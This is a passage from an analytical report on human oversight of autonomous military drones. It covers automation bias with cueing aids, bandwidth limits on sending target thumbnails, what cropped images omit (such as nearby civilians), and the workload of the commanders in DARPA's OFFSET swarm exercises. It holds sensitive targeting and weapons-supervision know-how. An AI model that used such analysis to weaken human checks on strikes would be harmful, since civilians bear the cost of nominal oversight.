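An aid should help most when people find the task hard. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, accuracy in the hard task was about two percentage points higher with a more reliable aid than with a less reliable one. It was about one point higher than with no aid, a difference that could have been due to chance. There was no gain in the easy task, which fits the result of the Air Force's second experiment. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier research in which imperfect cues improved detection in military tasks.

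People who know the work may be less prone to automation bias than the typical volunteer in an experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. When experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent. This pattern fits the difference between the cadets and the public, and it makes it risky to apply online workers' error rates to trained soldiers.

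*Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* found that how reliable a cueing aid must be to help depends on the task and on the outcome researchers measure. An aid might help people find more vehicles without helping them identify the type. If an aid on an armed drone found 20 more military trucks but led to two more strikes on civilian trucks, it would improve the detection rate, but few commanders should accept it on that basis.

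The operator would also be more likely to miss targets that the software can't recognise. In the example with 90 per cent of targets marked, the operator misses 5 per cent of the marked targets and 60 per cent of the unmarked ones. An enemy who learned which camouflage defeats the software could therefore use it to make a vehicle harder for the operator to find, even if a person searching without cues would have spotted it.

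## Still images in place of live video

In the Air Force's video experiments, people could see both the targets and the ground between them. An operator may get no video if the drones are being jammed or share one narrow radio channel. Each drone instead sends a confirmation request with a thumbnail of what it detected, and the operator has to judge the target from that.

### What fits through a narrow link

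Besides the thumbnail, label and position, a request might include the time of the photograph and a confidence score. The software calculates this score, often between 0 and 1, to rate how well the image matches the label. If the link allows, the drone might add a short video clip.

Suppose the thumbnail takes up 30 kilobytes and the link carries 50 kilobits per second. (Both figures are assumptions, and a real link loses some capacity to interference.) A byte is eight bits, so the time to send the image is:

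30 × 8/50 = 4.8 seconds

A 50-kilobit-per-second link would have to be 20 times as fast to carry live video at 1 megabit per second. It could send the label, score, position and time, which might total 100 bytes, in less than a fiftieth of a second, so there is little reason to leave them out.

A five-second clip of that video would take 100 seconds to send, more than three times the 30-second response window in the queueing example. Three stills taken a second apart could show whether the truck was moving, but sending them would take 14.4 seconds, nearly half the window.

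In the earlier example of four drones reaching a convoy together, the operator answered two of the four requests in time. If the first image takes 4.8 seconds to arrive, those two answers come after 19.8 and 34.8 seconds, and only one is in time.

### Systems that send pictures

The Tomahawk, the cruise missile in the Navy experiment, can send a photograph in flight. Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* reports the manufacturer's account of a test in which a missile took a picture, sent it to fleet headquarters by satellite and then circled. Controllers in Bahrain gave it a new aim point, and it hit a target on an island range off California. Circling gave them time they wouldn't have with a drone already diving at a truck. Only one missile flew, and the company simulated the rest. The account doesn't mention software that picks out targets, so the test shows people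 redirecting a weapon after receiving a still image, but not checking a computer's detection.

In other designs, onboard software chooses what to send. Boehrer, Gabriel and colleagues (2020), in *Onboard ROI selection for aerial surveillance*, used a 65-megapixel camera that takes 35 frames per second. Their system sends the regions around objects of interest at full resolution and frame rate, plus a shrunken version of the rest of the scene to give the operator some context. SPIE's *Improved aerial surveillance using onboard image processing* describes a drone payload that scans images in flight and sends less data to the ground. The operator chooses which scanning algorithms it runs, which gives them some control over what the drone looks for.

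The trade publisher UST Media describes a system that replaces compressed video with a still every 200 or 300 milliseconds, because noise and distortion in the video make it hard to pick out a target. The stills would be clearer, but they would not save much bandwidth unless they were much smaller than 30 kilobytes each. At that size, four stills per second add up to 960 kilobits, almost as much as the 1-megabit video.

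MAVLink's *Image Transmission Protocol* splits a camera image into small chunks and sends them over the same messaging system that drones use for other data. Its designers originally meant it for small images on a low-bandwidth channel, and now recommend other methods for general use. Keeping the correct position and time attached to an image can be harder than sending it. UST Media warns that this becomes a significant challenge when machine-learning software edits the video before sending it. If they don't match, the operator could approve a truck in the image while the request gives another truck's position.

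### What a crop leaves out

A thumbnail cropped closely around a target discards nearly all of the video frame. In the third Air Force experiment, Carretta and colleagues found that the average target in the larger videos, which were 640 by 480 pixels, covered 5,225 pixels, or 1.7 per cent of the frame. A thumbnail twice as wide and twice as tall as that target would still leave out about 93 per cent of the frame.

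The part missing from the image of the truck beside the wood could include the farmhouse, a red cross on a nearby tent or a family walking up the track. A wider crop would include more of this, but at the same file size it would show the truck in less detail. As a compromise, Boehrer and colleagues' system includes a shrunken background, which could show the farmhouse. But shrinking the scene tenfold in each direction would reduce a person from 50 pixels tall to five, perhaps too small to recognise.

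A still also leaves out movement. The operator can't tell whether the truck is arriving or leaving, or whether the people beside it are unloading ammunition or food. Some of the most important evidence may come just before or after the photograph, such as soldiers getting out of the truck and putting their hands up. Several stills would help with slow events, but only if the drone keeps its camera on the scene and has time to send them.

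### Eleven cues and the targets without one

The operator also gets no thumbnail of anything the software overlooked. The Air Force's second experiment, which used two levels of cueing software, can show how much this matters. Each video had 10 targets, and both versions produced 11 cues.

| In each five-minute video | Better software | Weaker software |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | 11 | 11 |
| Cues on real targets | 9 (82%) | 6 (55%) |
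| False cues | 2 | 5 |
| Targets without a cue | 1 | 4 |
| Average number of targets that people found using cues and video | 9.4 | 9.5 |

People found about 95 per cent of the targets with either version of the software because they could also search the video. If they had received only a thumbnail for each cue, someone who judged every thumbnail perfectly would have rejected all the false cues. But that person could have found at most nine targets with the better software and six with the weaker one, because there would have been no thumbnails of the targets the software missed.

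Real operators would also reject some genuine targets. Suppose they approve 95 per cent of the real cues and 20 per cent of the false ones. They would then approve 5.7 of the six real targets that the weaker software finds per video, and one false target. About 85 per cent of approvals would be right, compared with 55 per cent of the cues, so strikes would be much more accurate.

The operator cannot easily notice the targets that have no cue. Both versions create the same number of requests, and a log of approvals and rejections would show the false cues but not these targets. Somebody would have to search recorded video afterwards to find them.

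Civilians present the same problem. If the software detects vehicles but not people, a family behind the truck triggers no request, and the operator sees them only if they appear in the cropped image. The operator can therefore approve the truck without anyone having checked the area around it. An army might still call this human confirmation, but the operator would have confirmed only the truck's identity, and oversight of the safety of people nearby would be nominal.

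On a street this busy, the operator could keep up with requests from only one drone, although the 50-kilobit link could carry requests from five. Each drone sends eleven thumbnails every five minutes, which takes 53 seconds. At 15 seconds per judgement, the operator needs 165 seconds for one drone's requests and 330 for two, which is more than the five minutes available.

### People preferred video but found more in stills

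After the first Air Force experiment, the same 24 people studied a still for 15 seconds, then a 15-second video clip, and rated how much they could make out in each. They used the Civil National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale, which runs from 0 to 9 and describes what a viewer could do at each level. Video averaged 4.51 and stills 3.89, and 22 of the 24 rated video higher. On a simpler five-point scale of image quality, video averaged 2.96 and stills 2.43.

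Carretta and colleagues suggest that video gives people contextual cues and is a more natural way to look at a scene. But people always studied the still for 15 seconds before they saw the clip, which may have made the clip easier to interpret.

Neither type of image scored very well. At level 4 of the scale, a viewer can identify farm buildings as barns, silos or houses, but telling a saloon car from an estate car requires level 6. An operator who must decide whether a truck is military could need more detail than either type provided.

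These were also ratings, which don't measure how often people were right. In the third Air Force experiment, people watching one video rated a large display much easier to interpret than a small one (4.44 against 3.50 out of five), but they found no more targets on it. Ratings like these can therefore be a poor guide to what people will find in an image.

In studies that counted the targets people found, people have done better with still images than with moving video. Mardell, Witkowski and Spence (2014) had people search simulated drone footage for someone lost in a wilderness. In one version, the ground moved across the screen as it would in live video. The other showed a series of stills that covered the ground at the same speed, each staying on the screen until the next replaced it. People found significantly more targets in the stills.

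People who viewed stills also wrongly identified more objects as targets, so the stills may have made them more willing to report targets as well as better at seeing them. A slower drone improved the results with both stills and video, presumably because people had longer to look.

Skirlo, Matthews and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of relative effectiveness of video with serial visual presentation*, repeated the experiment with military targets in a forest and again found that people spotted a higher share of them in stills than in video. They point out that a drone typically takes about five seconds to pass over the area in its camera's view. At 30 frames per second, the resulting 150 frames contain nearly the same information as one still if the target isn't moving.

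Stills probably help partly because they give people more time to look. In the first Air Force experiment, the correlation between how long a target was in view and how often people found it was 0.70. A target in moving video may be gone after two or three seconds, while an operator can study a still until the response window closes. If jamming has also broken up the video, a single sharp image may be much better evidence.

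But the stills in these searches showed all the ground the drone flew over, including parts where a detector would have found nothing, so they are evidence for showing operators whole frames, not thumbnails of detections. *Assisting search and rescue through visual Attention* (Mardell, 2014) reports that cutting each still into smaller tiles and showing them for correspondingly shorter times made little difference to how many targets people found. Enlarging the tiles also made little difference. So the benefit seems to come from holding the picture still rather than from cropping it.

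Whole frames could also help with the targets the software misses. If a 30-kilobyte image of the full view were good enough, one drone could send an image every 4.8 seconds, just fast enough to cover all the ground it passed over. The operator could then find the truck that the software had overlooked. However, that would use the whole 50-kilobit link and most of the operator's attention, leaving no bandwidth and little attention for the other nineteen drones. Adding an occasional whole frame to the thumbnails would use less of both and still let someone estimate how much the software was missing.

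### Frame rate and compression

Stills are much less suitable when the target is faint and moving. In *Perceptual Study of the Impact of Varying Frame Rate on Motion Imagery*, Fenimore, Irvine and colleagues had nine people look for a small artificial "bug", only 1, 2 or 5 per cent darker than its background, in 288 ten-second clips. People detected and identified it correctly significantly less often below ten frames per second. Faster movement made it easier to detect at 30 frames per second but harder at one. At a high frame rate, movement can reveal a target that would be almost invisible in a photograph, so Skirlo and colleagues' comparison of one still with 150 frames applies only to a stationary target.

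More than 40 years ago, the US Army was looking for ways to protect drone video from jamming. *Video Bandwidth Reduction/Compression Research for the Army Remotely Piloted Vehicle System* (Agin, Hershberger and Lukosevicius, 1980) reports tests in which operators in a simulator looked for military vehicles in images compressed by different amounts. Compression to about 2 bits per pixel reduced detection and recognition only slightly. Heavier compression made single vehicles harder to detect but did not affect detection of groups of ten. At 2 bits per pixel, a 30-kilobyte thumbnail could contain 120,000 pixels, or 400 by 300. Modern compression probably does better, but a bad image is still likely to reduce detection of a lone truck more than detection of a column.

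The same research found that operators needed at least about two frames per second to search a large area by steering the camera. Once they had found a target, they could centre it with one frame roughly every eight seconds if the controls compensated for the image's movement. This rate is much lower than in Fenimore and colleagues' experiment, but the task was pointing a camera rather than recognising a faint object. *UAV Imagery Frame Rate and Resolution Requirements Study*, by Swartz, Wallace and colleagues, also found, using real mission imagery, that reducing either frame rate or resolution hurt performance, and that the task determined which mattered more. A drone might therefore do best to send a few detailed images of a parked truck and more frequent, coarser ones of people moving about.

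File size doesn't fully determine how useful an image is. Ewing and Woodruff (1996), in *Comparison of JPEG and fractal-based image compression on target acquisition*, hid simple rectangles in pictures of natural terrain and compressed them by factors of up to 35. The rectangles became significantly harder to detect with fractal compression than with JPEG. *Effects of image compression on sensor performance* notes that compressing images by factors of 50 or 100 can leave artefacts, false details that may stop people from detecting or identifying a target. These could be especially harmful in a thumbnail, where the operator has no second view to check against.

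The research is less helpful for choosing the length of a clip. Fenimore and colleagues always showed ten seconds, and the Air Force's comparison of stills and video always used fifteen, so neither tested how short a clip can be before it stops helping. Evidence on fast drones is also limited. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Determining Human Perceptual Envelope in Fixed Wing UAV Surveillance*, knew of no earlier work that measured how hard it is to recognise targets in drone video at the extremes, and they expect that surveying large areas quickly may exceed what people can do.

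### Adding a confirmation step

After people made more false alarms on small displays, Carretta and colleagues proposed a confirmation step in which the operator or someone else would review snapshots or short clips of each suspected target. They didn't test the idea, and they warned that it could significantly delay reports of targets. It could also increase misses, because someone studying a snapshot isn't watching for the next target.

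The delay could be acceptable when requests are rare. With the figures used here, sending and judging the thumbnail takes 19.8 seconds, which leaves about ten seconds of the window for any queue and for the answer to reach the drone. A second reviewer would let the operator keep watching the other drones but would reduce the staff savings.

The strongest evidence for reviewing stills comes from the Air Force's fourth experiment, in which people assigned munitions to nearly every target. They had top, side, front and back views of each target, and pictures of the possible targets beside the screen for comparison. On average, they rated their ability to classify the targets' priority at 3.83 out of 5. A drone passing a truck once may photograph only one side of it, so an operator with a single thumbnail shouldn't be expected to do as well.

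A label or score beside the thumbnail may also sway the reviewer, much as the claim of extensive testing swayed the West Point cadets. The Air Force's second experiment used squares without scores, so it can't show whether people would have trusted one marked "0.92" more than one marked "0.61".

A reliable score could help a busy operator choose which images to examine most carefully. A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of being right only if about nine in ten detections with that score are correct under similar conditions. That may stop being true when the drones move to a place with different vehicles or fewer targets. The software also calculates the score from the camera's image, so a high score on a blurred thumbnail is not independent evidence that the operator is looking at a military truck.

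## The DARPA OFFSET swarm and its commander's job

The experiments described so far used simulated vehicles or recorded images. In DARPA's OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) exercises, one "swarm commander" gave tasks to a swarm of real drones and ground robots in a mock town. The exercises provide strong evidence about whether one person can direct about a hundred vehicles, but little about whether that person can also judge targets, because they didn't require the commander to do so.

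### How the swarms grew

DARPA began OFFSET in 2017. The goal, as Walker, Hamell and colleagues explain in *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (2023), was a swarm of up to 250 vehicles that could help small infantry units in cities. Two teams built complete systems, one led by the research company Raytheon BBN and the other by the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman.

DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) counts six field exercises, numbered 0 to 6 because Covid-19 led to the cancellation of number 5. The first took place at a fire department training site in New York and the rest at military sites around the United States. According to DARPA (2019), teams in the June 2019 exercise had to isolate a mock city hall and secure an objective inside it, in runs of up to 30 minutes across two city blocks. In the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021,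 runs lasted up to three and a half hours in a town of about 45 buildings.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports that BBN's swarm grew from at most 55 drones and 30 ground robots in December 2019 to 139 drones and 44 ground robots at Fort Campbell. The Fort Campbell swarm was the team's entire fleet. The team had hoped to bring at least 250 vehicles, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023).

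Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* reports that one person directed 130 physical vehicles and 30 simulated ones. The two kinds looked almost the same on the commander's display. On Adams and colleagues' main data-collection days, the swarm had between 81 and 93 physical vehicles. The largest deployment they list had 110 drones and 30 ground robots, but both of BBN's commanders ran it together.

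### A plan, a library of tactics and a dispatcher

BBN's commander mostly gave orders to groups. Julie Adams, who worked on the system, compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes minor adjustments, according to Oregon State University. The system's "plays" are tactics, such as inspecting a building from outside, exploring its interior or following another vehicle.

Before each mission, the team combined tactics into a mission plan, which they could test in simulation. Some tactics began at once, and others began when an earlier one finished. The rest began when the commander decided to give a signal. One signal could start many tactics, so the commander could send out dozens of drones with one action.

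A program called the dispatcher turned the tactics into instructions for vehicles. The commander could name particular vehicles or a group, or leave the choice to the dispatcher, which picked the nearest free vehicles with the right equipment. Inspecting a building, for example, took four drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. The commander could order this by selecting the building, without choosing the drones.

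The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model they could turn, enlarge and move around. Pointing at a drone showed its battery level, equipment, current task and whether its position reports were up to date. A panel on the left listed the active tactics and let the commander end any of them. A panel on the right listed hazards and other discoveries. The commander worked in a closed room and couldn't see the real vehicles.

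### One mission from launch to target

The crew first set out the vehicles five metres apart, because GPS could misplace each one by up to five metres. Once the vehicles were switched on, the software assigned those connected to the network to roles in the plan. The commander loaded the plan and released the first signals. Each signal covered a different part of the town, which reduced the risk of drones colliding on the way.

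The drones then worked by themselves. Each climbed to a random height between 25 and 50 metres, planned a route and flew to its building. There it descended, often to about five metres above the ground, to look for printed markers that represented people, bombs, entrances and information. If other vehicles blocked its route, the drone drained its battery by hovering while it planned another.

Meanwhile, the commander gave tasks to vehicles waiting in the launch area. When a drone recognised a marker for an enemy fighter, an icon appeared on the commander's map, with a ring showing the range within which the fighter could "neutralise" a vehicle. A neutralised drone flew back to the launch area, and a neutralised ground robot drove to a medic if the swarm had found one. Drones also returned by themselves when they finished a task or ran low on battery, typically after 10 to 20 minutes. Another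 drone could then take over unfinished work.

In the second phase, the commander used information from the first. If a marker indicated that the high-value target was in a certain building, the commander could send vehicles there or release a part of the plan prepared for that purpose. Once the swarm had found the target, the commander moved on to the third phase, securing it. A vehicle with the right simulated weapon had to get close to the marker, and some markers required several vehicles with different equipment at the same time.

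Missions didn't always follow this typical plan. At Fort Campbell, the simulated enemy neutralised many vehicles before they got far into the town.

### The people around the commander

One person gave the BBN swarm its tasks, but others kept it running. Crew members changed drone batteries by hand during the mission. Safety spotters stood around the town with phones that vibrated when a vehicle came too close, because nobody could keep track of every vehicle by eye. Another team member set up the dispatcher's computer in a separate area and checked its connection to the radio network. At Fort Campbell, so many drones came back neutralised that someone had to wait for enough of them to land, then walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive them.

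The crew talked by walkie-talkie. An experimenter who sat beside the commander to measure workload passed on messages that needed the commander's response and announced the commander's decisions, such as an imminent launch. This probably made the commander's job easier. In the Navy missile experiment, by contrast, people often answered routine questions in a chat window while a missile needed redirecting.

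### When vehicles lost contact

BBN's vehicles communicated through an LTE mast, the kind that mobile phones use. They sent their positions and discoveries through it to the dispatcher, which relayed them to the commander and the other vehicles. A vehicle needed a clear line of sight to the mast, so it could lose contact when it went behind a building or trees. Adams and colleagues report that this happened periodically, and that the whole network failed during some sessions.

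The vehicles planned their routes onboard, so losing contact didn't necessarily stop their work. But two drones flying side by side couldn't share their positions unless both were in contact with the mast. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, the Northrop team's account of its own system, notes that this increased the risk of collisions.

The commander's orders to stop also went through the mast. If the commander ended a tactic while a drone carrying it out was behind a church, the order couldn't reach the drone until it regained contact, and the map might show the drone in the wrong place. That would rarely matter for a drone looking for markers, but it would matter for one about to attack. BBN designed its interface for a commander who would be near the fighting and have reliable, fast links.

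### Northrop's drawn orders

Northrop's operator gave orders by drawing on a map with a mouse. Drawing a circle ordered an aerial search, a line between two tactics made the second wait for the first, and a scribble over a tactic cancelled it. Vehicles then "bid" for each task based on their distance from it, battery level and condition, and a central program chose among the bids. In one run, the operator deployed all the available vehicles with nine tactics and 14 drawn areas, routes and other instructions.

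Northrop's team also started with central radio stations but found that concrete buildings created large dead zones. It switched to a mesh network, in which vehicles relay messages for one another, so the operator could often reach a vehicle behind a building through its neighbours. A separate emergency channel could make every drone land at once, but calling off a single drone still depended on the mesh network.

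At Fort Campbell, one Northrop operator ran 174 vehicles at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, but the team split the mental work among three people. The "swarm commander" decided what the swarm should do but did not control it directly. The operator turned those decisions into tactics, and a "health engineer" monitored the radio network and dealt with faulty vehicles. The team based these roles on how much responsibility it found one person could handle without being overloaded. With a field operations officer and eight or nine support staff, the crew numbered 12 or 13, or about one person for every 14 vehicles.

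Northrop's swarm did mostly reconnaissance. Its ground robots couldn't steer precisely enough to enter buildings by themselves, and its attempts to engage enemy fighters often failed because of similar errors. The figure of 174 vehicles under one operator therefore applies to searches, not assaults.

### Targets that came with labels

The printed markers were AprilTags, square black-and-white patterns that software reads as numbers. DARPA used them because the vehicles' onboard software could recognise them easily. The vehicles were small, commercially available models, and BBN's cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. When a vehicle read a marker, its software looked up the number in a table to identify what the marker represented, such as a civilian, an enemy fighter or a bomb, and triggered any response the vehicle needed to make. To neutralise an enemy, the vehicle exchanged a Bluetooth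 signal with a small device at the marker.

The commander therefore never had to decide from an image whether a person was a combatant, because the exercise's organisers had decided that when they gave each marker its meaning. BBN's vehicles sent only a notification of what they had recognised, without the kind of thumbnail discussed earlier. "We never send back a raw picture," Shane Clark, who led BBN's team, told Popular Science. The notification was enough in the exercise because the marker's number contained all the relevant information. With a real truck, the commander couldn't use the notification to check whether the vehicle had identified it correctly.

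The markers at Fort Campbell did resemble real identification in one way, because a vehicle had to come closer to learn more. From farther away it could read only a large outer pattern, which showed whether the marker represented a person or an object. Closer in, it could read an inner pattern that showed whether that person or object was friendly, hostile or harmless. But Northrop's vehicles handled most of this automatically too. The operator could open a vehicle's live video, but it would have shown a printed square.

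A vehicle could miss a marker, but once it had read one, there was little doubt about what the marker represented. The marker for a farmer's truck didn't look like a blurred marker for an army truck, and no enemy fighter put down a weapon and surrendered. OFFSET therefore can't provide a false-alarm rate to compare with those from the Air Force's video experiments, or show whether a busy commander would notice that the software had labelled a civilian as an enemy.

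The exercises tested tasking under conditions that laboratory simulations leave out. Batteries ran down, radios lost contact, drones got in one another's way and bad weather affected the hardware. The results are good evidence that one person with a prepared plan and a support crew can send out about a hundred vehicles and redirect them as information comes in. They are weaker evidence that an ordinary soldier could do it, since both of BBN's commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017.

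The detection rate suggests that the commander's job would be much harder if it included judging targets. In one run with 100 vehicles, Northrop's swarm detected about 600 markers in roughly the first 20 minutes, or one every two seconds. At the 15 seconds per judgement used in the earlier examples, checking them all would take two and a half hours. Many markers only labelled buildings or other harmless objects, but if one in ten represented a possible combatant, judging those 60 would still take 15 of the 20 minutes. With the commander busy 75 per cent of the time, the simple queueing model predicts that about 61 per cent of answers would miss a 30-second deadline, even if the commander spent no time directing the swarm.

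## The commander's workload in the last OFFSET exercise

Adams and colleagues fitted BBN's two swarm commanders with sensors during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, to find out whether directing a swarm brought them close to overload. The title of their paper is a question about whether a single human can supervise a swarm of 100 robots, and they answer "Yes!" in the introduction. Their main evidence is that the commanders' estimated workload reached overload only about 3 per cent of the time.

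### From heartbeat to workload score

A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a headset microphone recorded speech, and a meter on the table recorded noise. Software turned these readings into scores for four kinds of workload: cognitive, physical, auditory and speech. The cognitive score came from heart rate, heart-rate variability and changes in the noise, and the physical score came from heart rate, breathing and posture. A fifth kind, visual workload, had no sensor because the virtual-reality headset lacked an eye tracker and the commander couldn't wear a separate one with it.

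A different neural network estimated each of the four measured components, using 30 seconds of readings at a time. The software then added the components with equal weight and put in a typical value for any that the sensors had missed:

Overall workload = 100 × (measured components + assumed values for missing ones)/70.4

The divisor, 70.4, is the highest total in a computer model of an earlier laboratory task. Adams and colleagues counted a result of 25 or less as underload and 60 or more as overload. This scale doesn't measure the share of time the commander was busy, so its overload threshold of 60 isn't comparable to the 70 per cent utilisation threshold from the Navy missile experiment.

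The software produced a new estimate every five seconds. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate their stress, fatigue and each kind of workload from 1 to 7.

### Half an hour of overload in 17 hours

Over twelve shifts, the system produced 12,181 usable estimates, of which 377, or 3.1 per cent, indicated overload. The preprint, which Adams and colleagues posted in July 2023 after the journal *Field Robotics* had accepted the paper, gives 3.2 per cent in one place and 3.19 in another. The 3.19 figure comes from dividing 377 by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of by all the usable ones, an error too small to affect the argument.

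At five seconds each, the overload estimates add up to about 31 minutes in 17 hours. The commander the paper calls Swarm Commander 2 was overloaded in 4.8 per cent of estimates, and Swarm Commander 1 in 1.7 per cent. The table shows five of the twelve shifts, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

| Shift | Commander measured | Vehicles available | Overload estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
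| 11 November, 15:00 | 1 | 26 simulated | 72 of 761 | 9.5% |
| 14 November | 1 | Up to 93 physical, plus simulated | 12 of 2,217 | 0.5% |
| 16 November | 2 | 91 physical, later 30 simulated | 127 of 1,648 | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | 2 | Changed repeatedly | 76 of 1,250 | 6.1% |
| 18 November, 13:30 | 1, sharing the swarm with 2 | 140 physical, later 50 simulated | 0 of 1,046 | 0% |

The highest share came on a day when rain forced the team to run simulated vehicles in a hotel conference room, and Commander 1 had only 26 of them. Three days later, the same commander had more than three times as many physical vehicles and was almost never overloaded. The comparison is rough, partly because the microphone wasn't working on the hotel day and the speech score was an assumed value. Still, overload did not appear to rise with the number of vehicles in these shifts, which fits the laboratory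 evidence that the pace and kind of work matter more.

### 16 November: a launch in front of visitors

On 16 November, DARPA's guests watched the first 35 minutes of the shift. The team wanted to launch all 91 physical vehicles at once and keep as many as possible moving. Fifteen minutes before the start, Commander 2 rated their stress at 7, the maximum.

Loading and starting the mission plan took seconds, although the plan launched eight tactics with many vehicles each. The difficulty came afterwards, when drones and ground robots blocked one another. Vehicles normally clear such blockages themselves while the commander waits. With visitors watching, Commander 2 started writing new tactics within minutes to free the blocked vehicles and send out more, and the workload estimate rose above 60.

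Workload reached its peak of 70.23 at 10:07. By then the commander was trying to tell which vehicles were still blocked over the launch area, and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been neutralised by the simulated enemy. Workload climbed again while the crew changed batteries and the commander prepared the next tactics. Between 10:19 and 10:20 the commander issued 14 tactics, which caused more blockages. The longest overload before the guests left lasted two minutes and ten seconds.

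In those 35 minutes, 70 of 432 workload estimates (16.2 per cent) were in the overload range, equivalent to nearly six minutes. The share then fell to 4.7 per cent, but the shift's longest spell of overload, three minutes and 35 seconds, began at 10:43, when nobody was watching. The commander was again trying to work out how many vehicles were active, how many the enemy had neutralised and how many drones needed new batteries. Northrop's team gave much of this work to a separate health engineer.

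The pattern matches Adams's account in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an interview about the study. Workload rose while a commander was preparing a tactic and dropped once the vehicles had received it. Starting a ready-made plan made almost no difference. Group commands kept the tasking manageable, as the fan-out research would suggest, but the commander still had to sort out vehicles whose condition was unclear.

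Both commanders said that choosing vehicles one by one added to their workload. One called it tedious and error-prone, and said that whenever the automatic allocation couldn't be trusted, selecting vehicles by hand left no attention for anything at a higher level. Moving a ground robot into the exact spot beside a marker was also laborious. A commander who had to intervene in many individual attacks would often have to do this kind of work.

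### 17 November: wind and a failing network

The team intended to use 118 physical vehicles in the next day's midday shift. Gusts reached 28 miles per hour, the strongest they had faced during a shift, so they planned to test two drones first. The LTE network then failed repeatedly for an hour and a half. Each time the team restarted the network, they also had to restart the dispatcher and all the vehicles.

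At 12:37, Commander 2 prepared the order for the two test drones, and the software behind the virtual-reality display crashed. After a restart, the drones took off, but the display didn't show their tactic. The commander repaired the interface during the mission, and the commander's estimated workload reached overload at 12:40. The experimenter was distracted and missed the workload question planned for that moment, so the commander's own ratings don't cover one of the hardest parts of the shift.

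The longest overload in the study came between 12:44 and 12:48 and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, with an average workload estimate of 65. The team was switching to 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was trying to issue tactics through a system that still didn't work. Half an hour later, with the software running, the commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles carrying out tasks, and the workload estimates stayed mostly in the normal range.

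The team tried again at 13:31 with 81 physical vehicles and 30 simulated ones. Some of the older 3DR Solo drones began to fall almost immediately, probably because the wind tilted them beyond their configured limit. Colleagues asked the commander to call the rest back, but for about four minutes the commander couldn't, because the interface was receiving no data from the vehicles. The commander found the fault, changed a communication port and began ordering the Solos home at 13:37.

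This episode is the closest the study comes to a supervisor needing to stop something that is going wrong. The workload estimates rose during it, but they measure the person's effort, not whether an order got through. The score can be low even when orders can't get through, as happened in the final shift on 18 November. The two commanders lost contact with their vehicles at about 14:35. Five minutes later, Commander 1's estimated workload was 34, close to the lowest of the shift, presumably because there was little to do until the network came back.

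Commander 1 described another case in which position reports were at least half a minute late. The team knew the map was wrong but kept assigning tasks. "We were flying blind," the commander said. The response window in the earlier queueing example was also half a minute, so a supervisor judging a truck on such a map might be looking at a situation that an order could no longer change.

### How far to trust the estimates

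The missing eye tracker is probably the most serious weakness. After the exercise, Commander 1 attributed 35 per cent of their workload to its visual component, more than to any other, and Commander 2 attributed 20 per cent to it. Without eye tracking, the formula used a fixed average for visual workload, taken from a model of a person supervising a single large drone. Its estimate would therefore be too low whenever the commander was searching the display harder than average, and too high during quiet periods.

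Adams and colleagues argue that leaving the component out would have underestimated the total, and that assuming its maximum value would have been unrealistic because all five components are unlikely to be overloaded at once. They still call the use of a model here a clear limitation. The team had considered buying a headset with an eye tracker but gave it a low priority.

A factory setting made the noise meter stop recording at some point in every shift. Only five shifts had any good readings, and these made up just 22 per cent of the data from those shifts. The researchers filled the gaps with random values around the average of the good readings, about 61 decibels. They consider this more accurate than leaving the gaps. It should give a plausible average, but random values can't show whether people were talking to the commander at a particular moment. The random values also affected the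 cognitive score, which depended partly on noise. The speech score had gaps too, on 11 and 12 November and in the last shift.

Stress pushed the score the other way, because a nervous person's heart beats faster even when they are standing still, and the software could count this as physical work. During the long overload at 10:43 on 16 November, the physical score was 63, higher than the cognitive score of 56, although Commander 2 wasn't moving nearly enough to explain it. Adams and colleagues attribute the excess to stress and fatigue, so part of that overload may have been a false alarm. They think that the cognitive score was much less affected, and that combining several measures limits the error.

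The neural networks had been trained on a different task, in which people in a laboratory supervised one simulated aircraft. Its four jobs were spread over several monitors, and people had to walk around a table to reach some of them. Software adjusted the automation to each person's workload. Adams and colleagues chose these networks because the field exercise varied too much for them to build a model specific to it, and the laboratory task was the most similar one they had. The method had also worked across different tasks and people in earlier tests.

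The threshold of 60 also came from the earlier work. The study doesn't show that a swarm commander starts making mistakes at 60, or that one at 55 is safe. The study reports that the commanders completed their missions but doesn't score their decisions, so their workload can't be compared with how well they decided.

The commanders' own ratings don't support the estimates much either. At 10:43 on 16 November, Commander 2 rated their overall workload at 39 out of 100, the second-lowest answer of the shift, while the software estimated it at 61. The highest rating, 53, came at the end, when the estimate had fallen to 45. Across the twelve shifts, the correlation between the average rating and the average estimate is only about −0.1, calculated from the paper's figures. However, self-ratings have well-known problems, as Adams and colleagues point out, and the two commanders may have used the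 scale differently.

The shape of the curves provides better support. When Commander 1 was waiting for others during the last shift, the cognitive score was around 12, and it rose above 50 when the commander was issuing tactics. The software could evidently distinguish a busy commander from an idle one, but it is much less certain that it could distinguish a busy commander from an overloaded one, which the 3 per cent figure depends on.

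### Can one person supervise 100 robots?

News accounts simplified the result. The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* reported that one person could supervise the swarm without "undue workload". Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* says that the researchers deployed up to 250 vehicles simultaneously, but that figure was the programme's goal. In the largest shift of the final exercise, the commanders deployed 110 of the 190 physical and simulated vehicles available.

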